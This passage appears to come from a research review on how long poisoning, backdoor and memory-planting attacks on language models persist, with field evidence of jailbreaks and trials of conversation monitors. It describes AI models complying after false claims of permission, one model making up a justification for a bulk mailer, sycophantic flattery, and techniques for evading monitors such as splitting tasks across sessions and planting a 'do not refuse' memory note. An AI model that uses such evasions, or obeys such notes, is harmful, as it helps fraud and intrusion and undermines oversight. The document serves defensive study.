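The defences did better when Hossain and colleagues tuned each one against a weaker attack, which used at most 64 steps and data that was only 2% harmful. One method, Booster, cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B. A fine-tuning service can limit the number of steps and require mostly harmless data, so these defences may be more useful to a company that fine-tunes copies of its model for customers than to one that publishes its weights.

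## Follow-up tests of how long a shift lasts

Most of the experiments so far measured a model's answers soon after exposure, so they do not show whether the change lasts. The right test for that depends on where the change is stored. A lasting change in the context would still affect answers after more turns on other subjects. One in agent memory would still affect them in later sessions, and perhaps after someone had tried to delete the notes. One in the weights would survive further training.

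### Measuring retention

One measure works in all three places. Retention is the share of the original excess over the clean rate that remains at a later test:

retention = (later rate − clean rate) ÷ (rate just after exposure − clean rate)

Suppose an untouched model gives the attacker's answer to 5% of questions, and the rate rises to 65% after exposure, then falls to 20% after later training. The excess over the untouched model has fallen from 60 points to 15, so retention is 25%. Dividing 20 by 65 would give 31%, which is too high because it counts answers the model would have given anyway.

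Later training can also change the clean model's rate, so researchers need a clean model that has gone through the same training for comparison. If that training would have lowered the clean rate from 5% to 2%, the remaining excess is 18 points and retention is 30%. Retention is also unreliable when the original effect was small. If the quiz assistant gained only eight C answers in 100, a chance swing of four answers would change its retention by 50 percentage points.

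### Later turns and later sessions

Experiments on context provide little evidence about how long a shift lasts. Escalation attacks usually stop at the first success, and the 25-turn pressure conversations ended when the model gave in. Neither design shows whether the model would return to its usual answers after ten turns about something else. Without a memory feature, the shift should not carry over into a new conversation. The replay study doesn't contradict this, because it sent the attacker's last messages again.

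*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content led ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store false memories that they could still use after the original text was gone. Yang and colleagues isolated this effect by starting every session with an empty context, so that only memory could carry the planted instruction forward. They compared tasks soon after the instruction was planted with tasks more than 30 sessions later, in sequences of up to 60 sessions that mixed four areas of work.

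The planted text affected late tasks less often than earlier ones in four of the five memory systems. In the fifth, Letta, it affected about 15% of tasks throughout, and the agent still retrieved it in more than half of the late tasks. Yang and colleagues attribute this to Letta's core memory, which supplies the same notes across sessions. The late figures come only from the longer sequences, so some of the decline in the other systems may be due to differences in the tasks.

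Letta also gained the most protection from existing memories. When its memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, the agent retrieved the planted text in 8% of later tasks, down from 56%, and never acted on it. Existing notes may have kept the text out of core memory.

### Deleting a planted memory

In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can clean up their own memories. They ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. Malicious content "persisted" in 84.2% of cases, but "persisted" means only that the content was in memory at the end of the session that planted it.

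The agents then received a general request to repair their memory, which did not identify the bad note. They removed or neutralised the planted content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, kept all the legitimate notes they were supposed to keep in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. An agent that wiped its whole memory would remove the planted content but also lose the legitimate notes.

The result depended heavily on the combination of agent, memory system and model. With the A-MEM memory system and GPT-5.5, the OpenClaw agent made a full repair in 93% of poisoned cases and the Hermes agent in 24%. Chen and colleagues ran each case once, and their automated judge agreed with human labels about 91% of the time, so small differences mean little. They inspected the memory after the repair but did not run another task from it, so the removal rate does not measure how often the instruction's effect lasted.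 A copy of the instruction that the inspection missed could still affect later sessions.

### Backdoors and later safety training

The best-known study of durable changes to weights is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). According to *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), the team planted backdoors by fine-tuning models on large amounts of malicious data and found that later safety training on clean data might not overwrite them. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a well-learned backdoor, but not that an outsider could plant one. Zhang and colleagues question whether a real attacker would have enough access between pretraining and safety training to do so.

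In one study, researchers instead poisoned the pretraining data, where a developer can check much less of the text. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then fine-tuned each model on good answers and applied preference tuning with DPO. The table shows what remained of four separate attacks.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Effect after both stages of clean training |
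|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of replies |
| Repeating private text from the prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Preferring a product or a false fact | No | Consistent shift toward the attacker's choice |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe replies |

Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after this training, which is a much weaker claim than high retention. They could not easily measure most of the attacks before the models had learned to hold a conversation, so there is no starting rate from which to calculate retention. They also stopped testing after DPO. *LLM Hypnosis* is even weaker evidence that a shift lasts, because it tested the models right after the poisoned training.

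The shift toward a product or a false fact is the most similar of the four to the quiz attack, and it affects every user because it needs no trigger. It persisted on questions worded differently from those in the poisoned text. However, the test compared the probabilities of two prepared sentences, so it doesn't show how often the model would produce the false claim when generating its own answer.

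Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor after each stage of later training. They trained three Qwen3 models from scratch and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. Given the trigger, a poisoned agent would run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's program. One version of the backdoor used a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, and the other used a rare string of symbols. The table gives the share of prompts on which the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the command at least once in 32 tries.

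| Trigger | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Clean models never produced the command, so retention from the first column to the last is about 101% for the ordinary trigger and 80% for the rare one. Counting a success if any of 32 tries works makes sense when an attacker needs only one, but it can hide a decline. If the success rate per try fell from 50% to 10%, this measure would fall only from nearly 100% to 97%.

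Measured retention also depends on the starting point. Before fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate was low because the model hadn't yet learned the format of the conversations. Retention measured from that point would be far above 100%, since clean training raised the success rate.

### Why some shifts survive

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, by contrast, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that preference tuning almost eliminated a backdoor. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present. Poisoning 2% of the 4,500 refusal examples, about 90, was enough to give the backdoor a success rate above 90%. After clean preference tuning, by either DPO or reinforcement learning with a reward model, the rate was close to zero.

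All three teams used preference data from the same public collection, meant for training models to handle harmful requests safely. In two of the studies, this training removed the effect of backdoors for harmful requests but not of backdoors that produced gibberish or malicious commands, probably because it covered only the first behaviour. Examples of refusing dangerous requests directly counteract a backdoor that makes the model comply with them, but they don't directly counteract one that changes what the model does when it sees a particular string in a computer task.

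A trigger can partly protect a shift by keeping it out of later training. The harmful-request backdoors had triggers, but clean examples without the triggers still weakened them. In Hu and colleagues' last stage, however, the backdoor survived training on ordinary command-line tasks without the trigger. The later examples were relevant in both cases, so the difference may come from how the model represents the triggered behaviour or how much poisoned data it was trained on.

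The amount and timing of the poison may also explain why *Sleeper Agents* found more durable backdoors than Zhang and colleagues did. Another possible explanation for the harmful-request result in the pretraining study is that the models were too weak to learn the backdoor properly, which would have left little for safety training to remove. They were trained on only about 5% as much text as the original models they copied, and they often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present.

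Larger models seem to retain some backdoors better. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the final success rate with the ordinary trigger was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion, though all three models trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison. Zhang and colleagues found a clear increase with size only for leaking private text. None of these experiments used a model above 8 billion parameters, so extending the trend to today's largest models would be a guess.

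### Returning to pretrained behaviour

Safety training is itself a shift in a model's answers, and it can wear off. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Their theory treats a model as a way of compressing its training data, because text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. When a small amount of new data disturbs the model, they find that roughly

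size of dataset × change in how well the model compresses it = the same for every dataset

If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the disturbance affects the safety data about 10,000 times as much as the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the weaker one stretches more. The theorem assumes that the model trains on all the data at once, though developers train in stages, and it also assumes a particular statistical distribution. It therefore gives a reason to expect the effect but not a reliable estimate of its size.

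In the first experiment, the researchers saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and collected answers from each. They then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and vice versa. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B) and three datasets. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model changed more easily.

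In the second, more direct experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews, so the effect isn't limited to safety. The initial drop was steeper with increasing model size in Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and with more pretraining in TinyLlama.

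An attacker should need only a few examples to steer a model back toward something common in its pretraining data, and the change should last well. An invented fact or an odd habit, such as always answering C, lacks that support in the pretraining data, so ordinary training should weaken it sooner unless it depends on a trigger or the training lacks relevant examples.

### Reversing emergent misalignment

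Emergent misalignment, a broad form of misbehaviour, can fade quickly with further training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each (140 in total, though the paper gives 120), only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to one ambiguous answer.

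Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% after the same number of steps. But on a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The copy retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from the original subject undo more of the training, while examples from another subject mainly stop its effects from spreading.

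They traced the misalignment to features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature, named "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text and became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the misaligned copies. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar results in four open models, where weakening individual features brought misalignment close to its original level.

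If bad examples mainly strengthen a pattern the model already has, a few good ones may be enough to weaken it again. That would explain why the recovery was so fast, but it would also mean that the pattern is still there. *An Emergent Mirage* reports a recovery that was largely illusory, which is another reason not to assume that a fast recovery is complete.

### Removal or suppression?

A behaviour that no longer appears in tests may be gone, or the model may still be able to produce it under other conditions. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of methods for making models forget, distinguishes three levels. Behavioural suppression means the model stops giving the unwanted output under normal prompts. Attenuation means its internal representation of the material is weaker but recoverable. True removal means neither its outputs nor its internal activations contain anything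 traceable to the material.

The easiest check is to bring back some feature of the original training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and tried to prevent or undo the misalignment with good conversations. They tested each copy of the model with the usual questions, then repeated them with an added instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text. This harmless instruction resembles the coding examples.

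| Training | Misaligned answers, usual test | Misaligned answers, with the coding cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with good conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code mixed with good conversations | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 good conversations | Close to 0% | 0.41% |

With mixed data, the model seems to have learned to misbehave only in contexts that look like code, which is in effect an unintended backdoor. The same thing happened with cooking. After GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes, 8.7% of its replies about boredom on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none of its replies about boredom on a road trip.

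Adding good conversations after the bad training worked much better than mixing them into it. The remaining 0.41% is roughly 10 answers in 2,400, concentrated in two of the eight questions, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. This is evidence of suppression, though weak. A retention figure also depends on the test questions, since the first row would look like almost complete success without the cue and a serious failure with it.

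Another check is to let an attacker interfere with later training. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference tuning deactivates a backdoor without removing it, because the backdoor worked when the attacker also poisoned the preference data. With reinforcement learning, poisoning 5% of that data had almost no effect on models without the earlier backdoor, but it had a strong effect on all but the smallest of the models that had it. However, the poisoned tuning in these runs replaced the clean tuning, so the backdoor may have survived because nothing had counteracted it.

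Their three-stage experiment on Llama 3 8B tests the claim more directly and provides evidence against it. After fine-tuning planted the backdoor, the model went through clean DPO and then poisoned reinforcement learning, which did not restore the backdoor. Clean training may therefore have removed more of it than the word "deactivates" suggests, although a stronger attempt to revive it might have succeeded.

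Retraining on the lost material is a harsher test. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports such a test of Qwen3-8B, using multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. The original model scored 64.8%, and a standard unlearning method lowered this to 38.9%. Fine-tuning for 25 steps on 100 examples from the same field raised the score to 61.0%, recovering about 85% of the loss. After 100 steps it was 64.5%. A model treated with the paper's own method recovered more slowly but still substantially, reaching 58.4% after 100 steps.

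A memorised secret came back even faster in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), which edited different parts of a small test model to stop it producing the secret, then trained it on the secret again. The model recovered the secret within one to three training steps. A detector reading its internal activations had recognised the memorised material perfectly all along. Training on related text that didn't contain the secret left the suppression intact, so a developer who ran only that test could wrongly conclude that the secret was gone.

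Fast relearning alone doesn't prove that a behaviour was suppressed, because some behaviours are easy to learn from scratch. The test also needs a model that never had the behaviour and receives the same few examples. If the treated model learns the behaviour faster, it has kept some of its original training.

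## Evidence from systems in public use

People who attack public AI systems rarely leave a record of their failures, so researchers can seldom calculate a success rate from evidence outside the laboratory. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes one of the clearest records, a set of prompt logs that Cisco's threat research group, Talos, recovered from people using AI for hacking and fraud. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini save these logs on the machines they run on. The attackers had exposed the files online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

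Talos concludes that the models' safeguards gave little protection. It found no sophisticated tricks, and "most of the time" the user said they were allowed to do the work. It doesn't report how many logs, sessions or attackers it examined, how often such a claim was enough, or how often people split a task across sessions. It gives counts only for individual cases, such as 64 sessions from one person and two very long ones from another.

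Biasini told Axios that companies should build their own safeguards and not trust the models'. Cisco sells security products, including tools for protecting AI systems, so it could benefit from that advice. The post quotes only excerpts from the logs, so outsiders can't check whether the cases it describes are typical.

### Claims of permission

Several of the cases include an objection from the model, which makes them more informative than a list of successful attacks.

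| User | What the model objected to | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk-mail sender (5 sessions) | Mailing people who had not signed up, which it called close to phishing | It dropped the objection when the sender claimed the recipients as former users |
| Portuguese-speaking security tester (64 sessions) | Running an exploit against a live website, and making a form to collect passwords | In other conversations, it attacked passwords after brief claims of ownership |
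| Inexperienced bug hunter | Testing a company's systems without proof of authorization | It sometimes continued when the user repeated that this was bug-bounty work |
| Spanish-speaking attacker | Looking for weaknesses in an app | The attacker switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work |

The mail case resembles the experiments in which a user argues a model out of a correct answer. When the sender first objected on legal grounds, the model conceded a general point but still said the messages were deceptive. It reversed its view only after the sender claimed that the addresses came from the service's own past users. The model then offered an explanation for why the mailing lists' names pointed to other companies. The sender hadn't suggested it, and had elsewhere described the lists as separate outside audiences.

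By Bayes' rule, such a claim is weak evidence that the user is authorized. Suppose 90% of authorized users mention their permission and 60% of unauthorized users falsely claim it. The claim then multiplies the odds of authorization by only 1.5, and this factor falls toward 1 as more attackers learn to make the claim. A document that is hard to forge would be much better evidence, so the model in the third row was right to request one. Repeating the words "bug bounty" added almost no information.

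These cases show that models in public products can comply after a user makes an unsupported claim of permission, but not how often they do. For example, 50 sessions in which a claim worked would be a success rate of 83% if attackers had made such claims in 60 sessions, but 5% if they had made them in 1,000. Unlike a list of known break-ins, a prompt log includes refusals, so Talos could have counted the sessions in its collection that contained a claim of permission and reported how many ended in compliance.

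Even that rate might not apply to attackers in general. The collection includes only people who were careless with their files, and anyone who gave up after an early refusal would have left little to find. The logs also lack a control for the claims of permission. A model might have carried out many of the tasks, such as running a mail server or scanning a website, without any such claim. In the Wharton experiments on persuasion, newer models complied with about a third of objectionable requests without any persuasion.

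A second set of logs comes from a single attacker. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes how the attacker copied AI agents onto another person's server. The server's owner found them and gave the whole working directory to researchers, who concluded that the attacker didn't need to be an expert and only had to frame the requests correctly. This separately obtained evidence supports Talos's account, but researchers studied the case only because the attacker succeeded.

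### When the model complies and the attack fails

An attack can fail even when the model complies. The assistant helped the Portuguese-speaking tester try about 1.9 million passwords, but none worked. A Chinese-speaking user presented attacks on live services as a hacking competition, and the assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions over two sessions. It found recordings that outsiders could reach without an account, but its later attempt to take control of a server failed. Laboratory studies that score only the model's reply would count both cases as successes for the attacker.

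One model refused the Spanish-speaking attacker in the table, but the attacker got what they wanted from another, so the first model's success rate was irrelevant to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* describes another case, in which a model helped a beginner build a tool for flooding websites with traffic and objected only after the basic version worked.

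The number of targets is known in one case, where a French-speaking attacker's tools had a list of 9,180 internet hosts. Biasini reports that the collected files came from 54 of them, about 0.6%. This measures how often the tools worked against servers, not how often the attacker could steer the model. Talos recovered no conversations in this case, so it doesn't show whether the model ever objected.

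### Splitting a task

Attackers also divided their work so that no single request revealed its purpose. The clearest example is Hephaestus, a set of tools that could run an entire intrusion without human help. Its operators wrote 15 procedures and defined more than a dozen AI agents with narrow roles, but gave none of the agents the full objective. Biasini calls this division the "core evasion technique" and reports little or no sign of refusals.

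The absence of refusals fits that explanation, but it would also fit a model willing to carry out the whole plan. Programmers routinely divide large jobs among agents for reasons unrelated to safeguards, and the operators also used neutral wording, which could have lowered the refusal rate by itself. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give the same model both the undivided and the divided plan, worded the same way. A monitor that sees one session at a time would have trouble recognising the divided version in any case, because the evidence of a common purpose is spread over several sessions.

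Axios reports a simpler method, in which attackers opened a new session partway through a task to get past restrictions. This could help because earlier refusals make later compliance less likely, as the STAR experiments found, and a new session removes those refusals from the context. It also removes the earlier requests, which might have revealed the user's goal. It isn't clear from the logs which effect matters more.

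### Cisco's tests of chatbots

Outside testers can supply the missing number of attempts if they publish it. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relays a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Cisco researchers had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. They gradually steered each conversation toward information that the chatbot was supposed to withhold. The account gives no success rate for any chatbot, doesn't explain who judged the replies, and includes no response from the companies. It therefore shows that the safeguards could fail, but not how many attempts it took.

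The article's headline gives 88% as the highest success rate. That figure matches the rate for a version of xAI's Grok, not any of the three chatbots, in an earlier Cisco study of 15 models. That study, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), used 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks that could adapt over several turns. The table shows six of the models, and some of the single-prompt rates come from SiliconANGLE (2026).

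| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Against most of these models, a persistent attacker succeeded much more often than the single-prompt rate suggests. The exception is Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which had a lower rate over several turns, as did the two other Nova models in the study. An attacker with several turns could send the single prompt first, so extra turns should not lower the success rate this much if the requests and judging are the same. The two sets of tests therefore probably differ in more than length. For instance, the single prompts included requests for profanity and specialised advice, which some developers may not try hard to block. Conley and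 Chang say their comparison locates risk but does not establish causes.

The rates are also less precise than the number of attacks suggests. The 6,986 attacks came from 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks in 97 conversations for each model. At a success rate of 25%, 466 independent attacks would give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If attacks within a conversation tended to succeed or fail together, the margin would be closer to 9 points, as it would be for 97 independent attacks. The difference between the two Claude models in the table could then easily be due to chance, but the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 could not.

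Conley and Chang tested models through the developers' programming interfaces, without the instructions and filters that surround a finished product, so public chatbots may do better. Switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its rate of harmful answers over several turns by about 45 points, to 43%. A user who doesn't know whether a product uses reasoning can't tell which of the two rates is closer to that product's. An earlier Cisco study, reported by Euronews (2025), ran 499 conversations of five to ten exchanges with models from seven companies and also found that longer conversations made harmful answers more likely.

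Stricter refusals can also block legitimate users, which these tests don't measure. Constantin also reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during an outbreak of hantavirus. A model can't easily tell a public health researcher from someone pretending to be one, and the attackers in the Talos logs exploited the same difficulty.

### Planted notes in products

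Some attackers saved their claims of permission to avoid repeating them. Talos found that a fraud operator, probably a Russian speaker, had saved a note in an assistant's memory that all targets were approved in advance and that the assistant should not refuse or question the work. Biasini considers this more durable than persuading the model in each conversation, because the note affects every later session. That is likely if the software always puts the note in the context. But the Talos post doesn't compare sessions with and without the note, so the size of its effect is unknown.

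In February 2026, Microsoft reported that businesses were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to try to change the memory of other people's assistants, whereas the operator was changing their own assistant's memory. Microsoft counted 50 prompts written to do this, but it counted only those in links from the email traffic it examined, so the true number is probably higher. The count also doesn't show how many people clicked.

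Neither source gives a success rate, because the Talos logs don't show how many attempts were made and Microsoft's count doesn't show how many succeeded. For a click to change an answer, the assistant must store the note, retrieve it and act on it. If these steps happened 60%, 50% and 20% of the time, only 6% of clicks would change the answer to a given question. In the laboratory these rates varied greatly between systems, so nobody can work out the effect from Microsoft's count alone.

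Microsoft did not measure the planted note's effect on recommendations. Researchers could do so by asking the same product questions from two accounts, one with the note and one without, and comparing how often the assistant named the company in each. The company would need to be a plausible but not obvious answer to these questions, since a well-known firm might appear in most recommendations anyway.

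### Long conversations without an attacker

Long conversations can weaken a model's safeguards even when the user isn't trying to get around them. In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during severe mental distress, OpenAI published a post called *Helping people when they need it most*. It wrote that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. For example, OpenAI said, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a person first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

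OpenAI's admission is good evidence that the problem exists, because the company had little to gain from making it and can see far more conversations than any outside researcher. However, the post doesn't give a rate or the conversation length at which the risk rises, and it doesn't compare long conversations with short ones on the same subject. Some of the difference could come from who has long conversations and what they discuss, since people in serious distress may write for longer and their later messages may be harder to answer safely.

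The company said the cause may have been degradation of the model's safety training. Since the weights stay fixed during a chat, the cause must be the context or how the surrounding software handles it. Many agreeable replies earlier in the conversation could make another one more likely. The developer's instructions may also have less influence when they are a small part of a very long text. The experiments with harmless filler support the idea that length can weaken refusals, but they used invented prompts and models much older than those in use now.

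### The sycophantic update of April 2025

User ratings can also steer a model when no one is attacking it. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind most ChatGPT conversations, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

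The mechanism is the same as in feedback poisoning, except that no user has to intend the result. A slight preference for agreeable replies is enough if many people share it. Such a preference is much harder to dilute than one attacker's false claim, because other users' ratings reinforce it.

The shift reached the public even though OpenAI had tested the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly wrong, but the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model included none specifically for sycophancy. User approval was a poor check because the model had been trained partly on it, so the trial would tend to reward the same fault.

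OpenAI knew what it had changed and released the result to everyone, so unreported failed attempts are not a concern here. The cause is uncertain because the update combined several changes, and the company published no experiment that removed the ratings and kept the rest. OpenAI offered its explanation as a belief. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a product's training can produce a broad shift toward flattery, but weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed. It also doesn't show that a small group could use the ratings to promote a chosen falsehood. Undoing the change was simple because OpenAI still had the earlier model and could restore it.

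### Tay

The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft took it offline in less than a day, after users got it to post racist and other abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, which it did not describe in detail.

It is disputed whether Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned hatred from its users, as people often claim. Many of its worst posts came from users who told it to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Other offensive replies were not word-for-word repetitions, and could have come from earlier conversations with users or from the material Microsoft used to build the bot. Settling the question would require knowing whether people who had sent nothing offensive began to receive worse replies as the day went on, and whether Tay stored anything from one user's conversation that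 could affect another's. Microsoft has not published the records that would show this.

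## Trials of detection methods

A useful trial of a monitor reports both the detection rate, which is the share of attacks the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags. Both are needed because a monitor that flags everything has a perfect detection rate but doesn't distinguish attacks from harmless cases.

### Observation scope

Observation scope is how much a monitor reads. In the survey by Li and colleagues, a turn-level monitor reads only the current message and reply, a session-level monitor reads the whole conversation, and a cross-session monitor links several conversations.

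In the quiz, a user who objects once to the answer B looks like an ordinary student. To detect a user who objects twenty times, to every answer except C, a monitor must process all twenty objections together. If the user spreads them over twenty conversations, a session-level monitor processes only one at a time and cannot detect the pattern. Li and colleagues argue for this last point but did not test it, because they found no implementation of a split attack that suited a controlled test.

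*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) points out that instructions can arrive in a retrieved document, without any message from the attacker, so a monitor that reads only the user's messages would miss them.

Seeing the whole conversation helps a monitor only if it combines the turns sensibly. If it scores each turn from 1 to 5 for risk and averages the scores, an attack with nine turns that score 1 and one that scores 5 gets 1.4, lower than a harmless chemistry lesson in which every turn scores 2. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis that rules out averaging for this purpose. Taking the highest score would catch this attack, but not one in which every turn looks mild.

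### Monitors that read the whole conversation

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, built a monitor out of prompted language models, with no additional training. One part scores the current message from 1 to 5. Another reads the history for signs of malicious intent, and a third judges whether the model's last reply could help someone do harm. The monitor then calculates

risk = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × *H*

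where *R* is the score of the current message and *H* combines the two earlier verdicts. The history counts in full when the current message looks harmless (*R* = 1) and not at all when the message is plainly dangerous (*R* = 5). Scores that never fall over three turns add a penalty. Above a risk of 3.5 the system refuses, and it then refuses everything else in that conversation.

Ma and colleagues compared THRD with SAGE and PROACT, two defences designed for single messages, which they applied to each turn separately. In the table, the attack is X-Teaming, run on HarmBench requests. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a collection of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

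| Defence | Attack success, Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success, Llama 3 8B | Harmless requests refused, Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless requests refused, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 86.7% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| PROACT | 63.5% | 47.4% | 19.7% | 16.8% |
| SAGE | 86.2% | 17.5% | 61.2% | 99.6% |
| THRD | 4.0% | 1.6% | 12.4% | 18.8% |

THRD first refused at the second turn or later in 82% of the attacks on Qwen and 71% of those on Llama. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that a monitor must consider earlier turns, but the second message may have been suspicious on its own. Their tests of removing parts of THRD are better evidence. On Llama, the part that scores the current message cut attack success from 86.7% to 33.3% by itself, and adding the parts that consider the history and replies cut it to 1.6%. Scoring single messages therefore accounted for more than half of the reduction.

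On one consumer graphics card, THRD took about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 with Llama, most of it spent reading the conversation history. That is a long wait in a chat product. The trial measured false alarms only on single prompts, so it left out the effect of THRD refusing every turn after its first alarm. If each harmless turn had a 1% chance of causing a refusal, 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations would end up locked.

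*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave its monitor, TurnGate, the more exact task of finding the first turn at which the conversation gives the user enough information to do harm. TurnGate reads the history, the new message and the model's unsent reply, whereas THRD checks a reply only after it has been sent and so can't withhold it.

Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on simulated attacks in chemistry and cybersecurity, each with its decisive turn labelled. They added harmless conversations that use the same technical vocabulary. The table gives results on conversations not used in training.

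| Monitor | Attacks missed | Attacks blocked too early | Attacks blocked at the right turn | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, a standard safety classifier | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading messages and replies | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with one label per conversation | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% | 39.1% |
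| TurnGate | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 16.6% |

Llama Guard received the whole conversation and still missed nearly every attack, so access to the full text is not enough to detect them. Counting early blocks, which also prevent the harm, TurnGate stopped 82.3% of attacks. It also blocked one in six harmless conversations, but these were designed to resemble attacks, and the rate on ordinary traffic should be much lower.

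Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor needs to read the model's replies, because the same questions are safe if the model answers only in general terms. The argument is sound, but the results in the table give it little support. GPT-5.2 missed fewer attacks when it read only the user's messages, though it also blocked twice as many harmless conversations. The trained monitors all read the replies, so comparing them doesn't show how much the replies help.

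TurnGate missed many more attacks in subjects it had not been trained on. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity. A version trained only on cybersecurity missed 41.2% of the chemistry attacks, compared with 11.8% for a version trained on chemistry.

Wei and colleagues, whose replays showed that an attack's last few messages are often enough, also retrained TurnGate. The original training method scores each decision to pass or block partly by what happens later in the conversation. They instead rewarded the monitor only for the current turn, and it worked nearly as well after they adjusted its threshold. The monitor still read the full history, so the change simplifies only the training.

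### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested its monitors on real traffic, which few academic teams can do. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output as it appears. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased computation by 23%.

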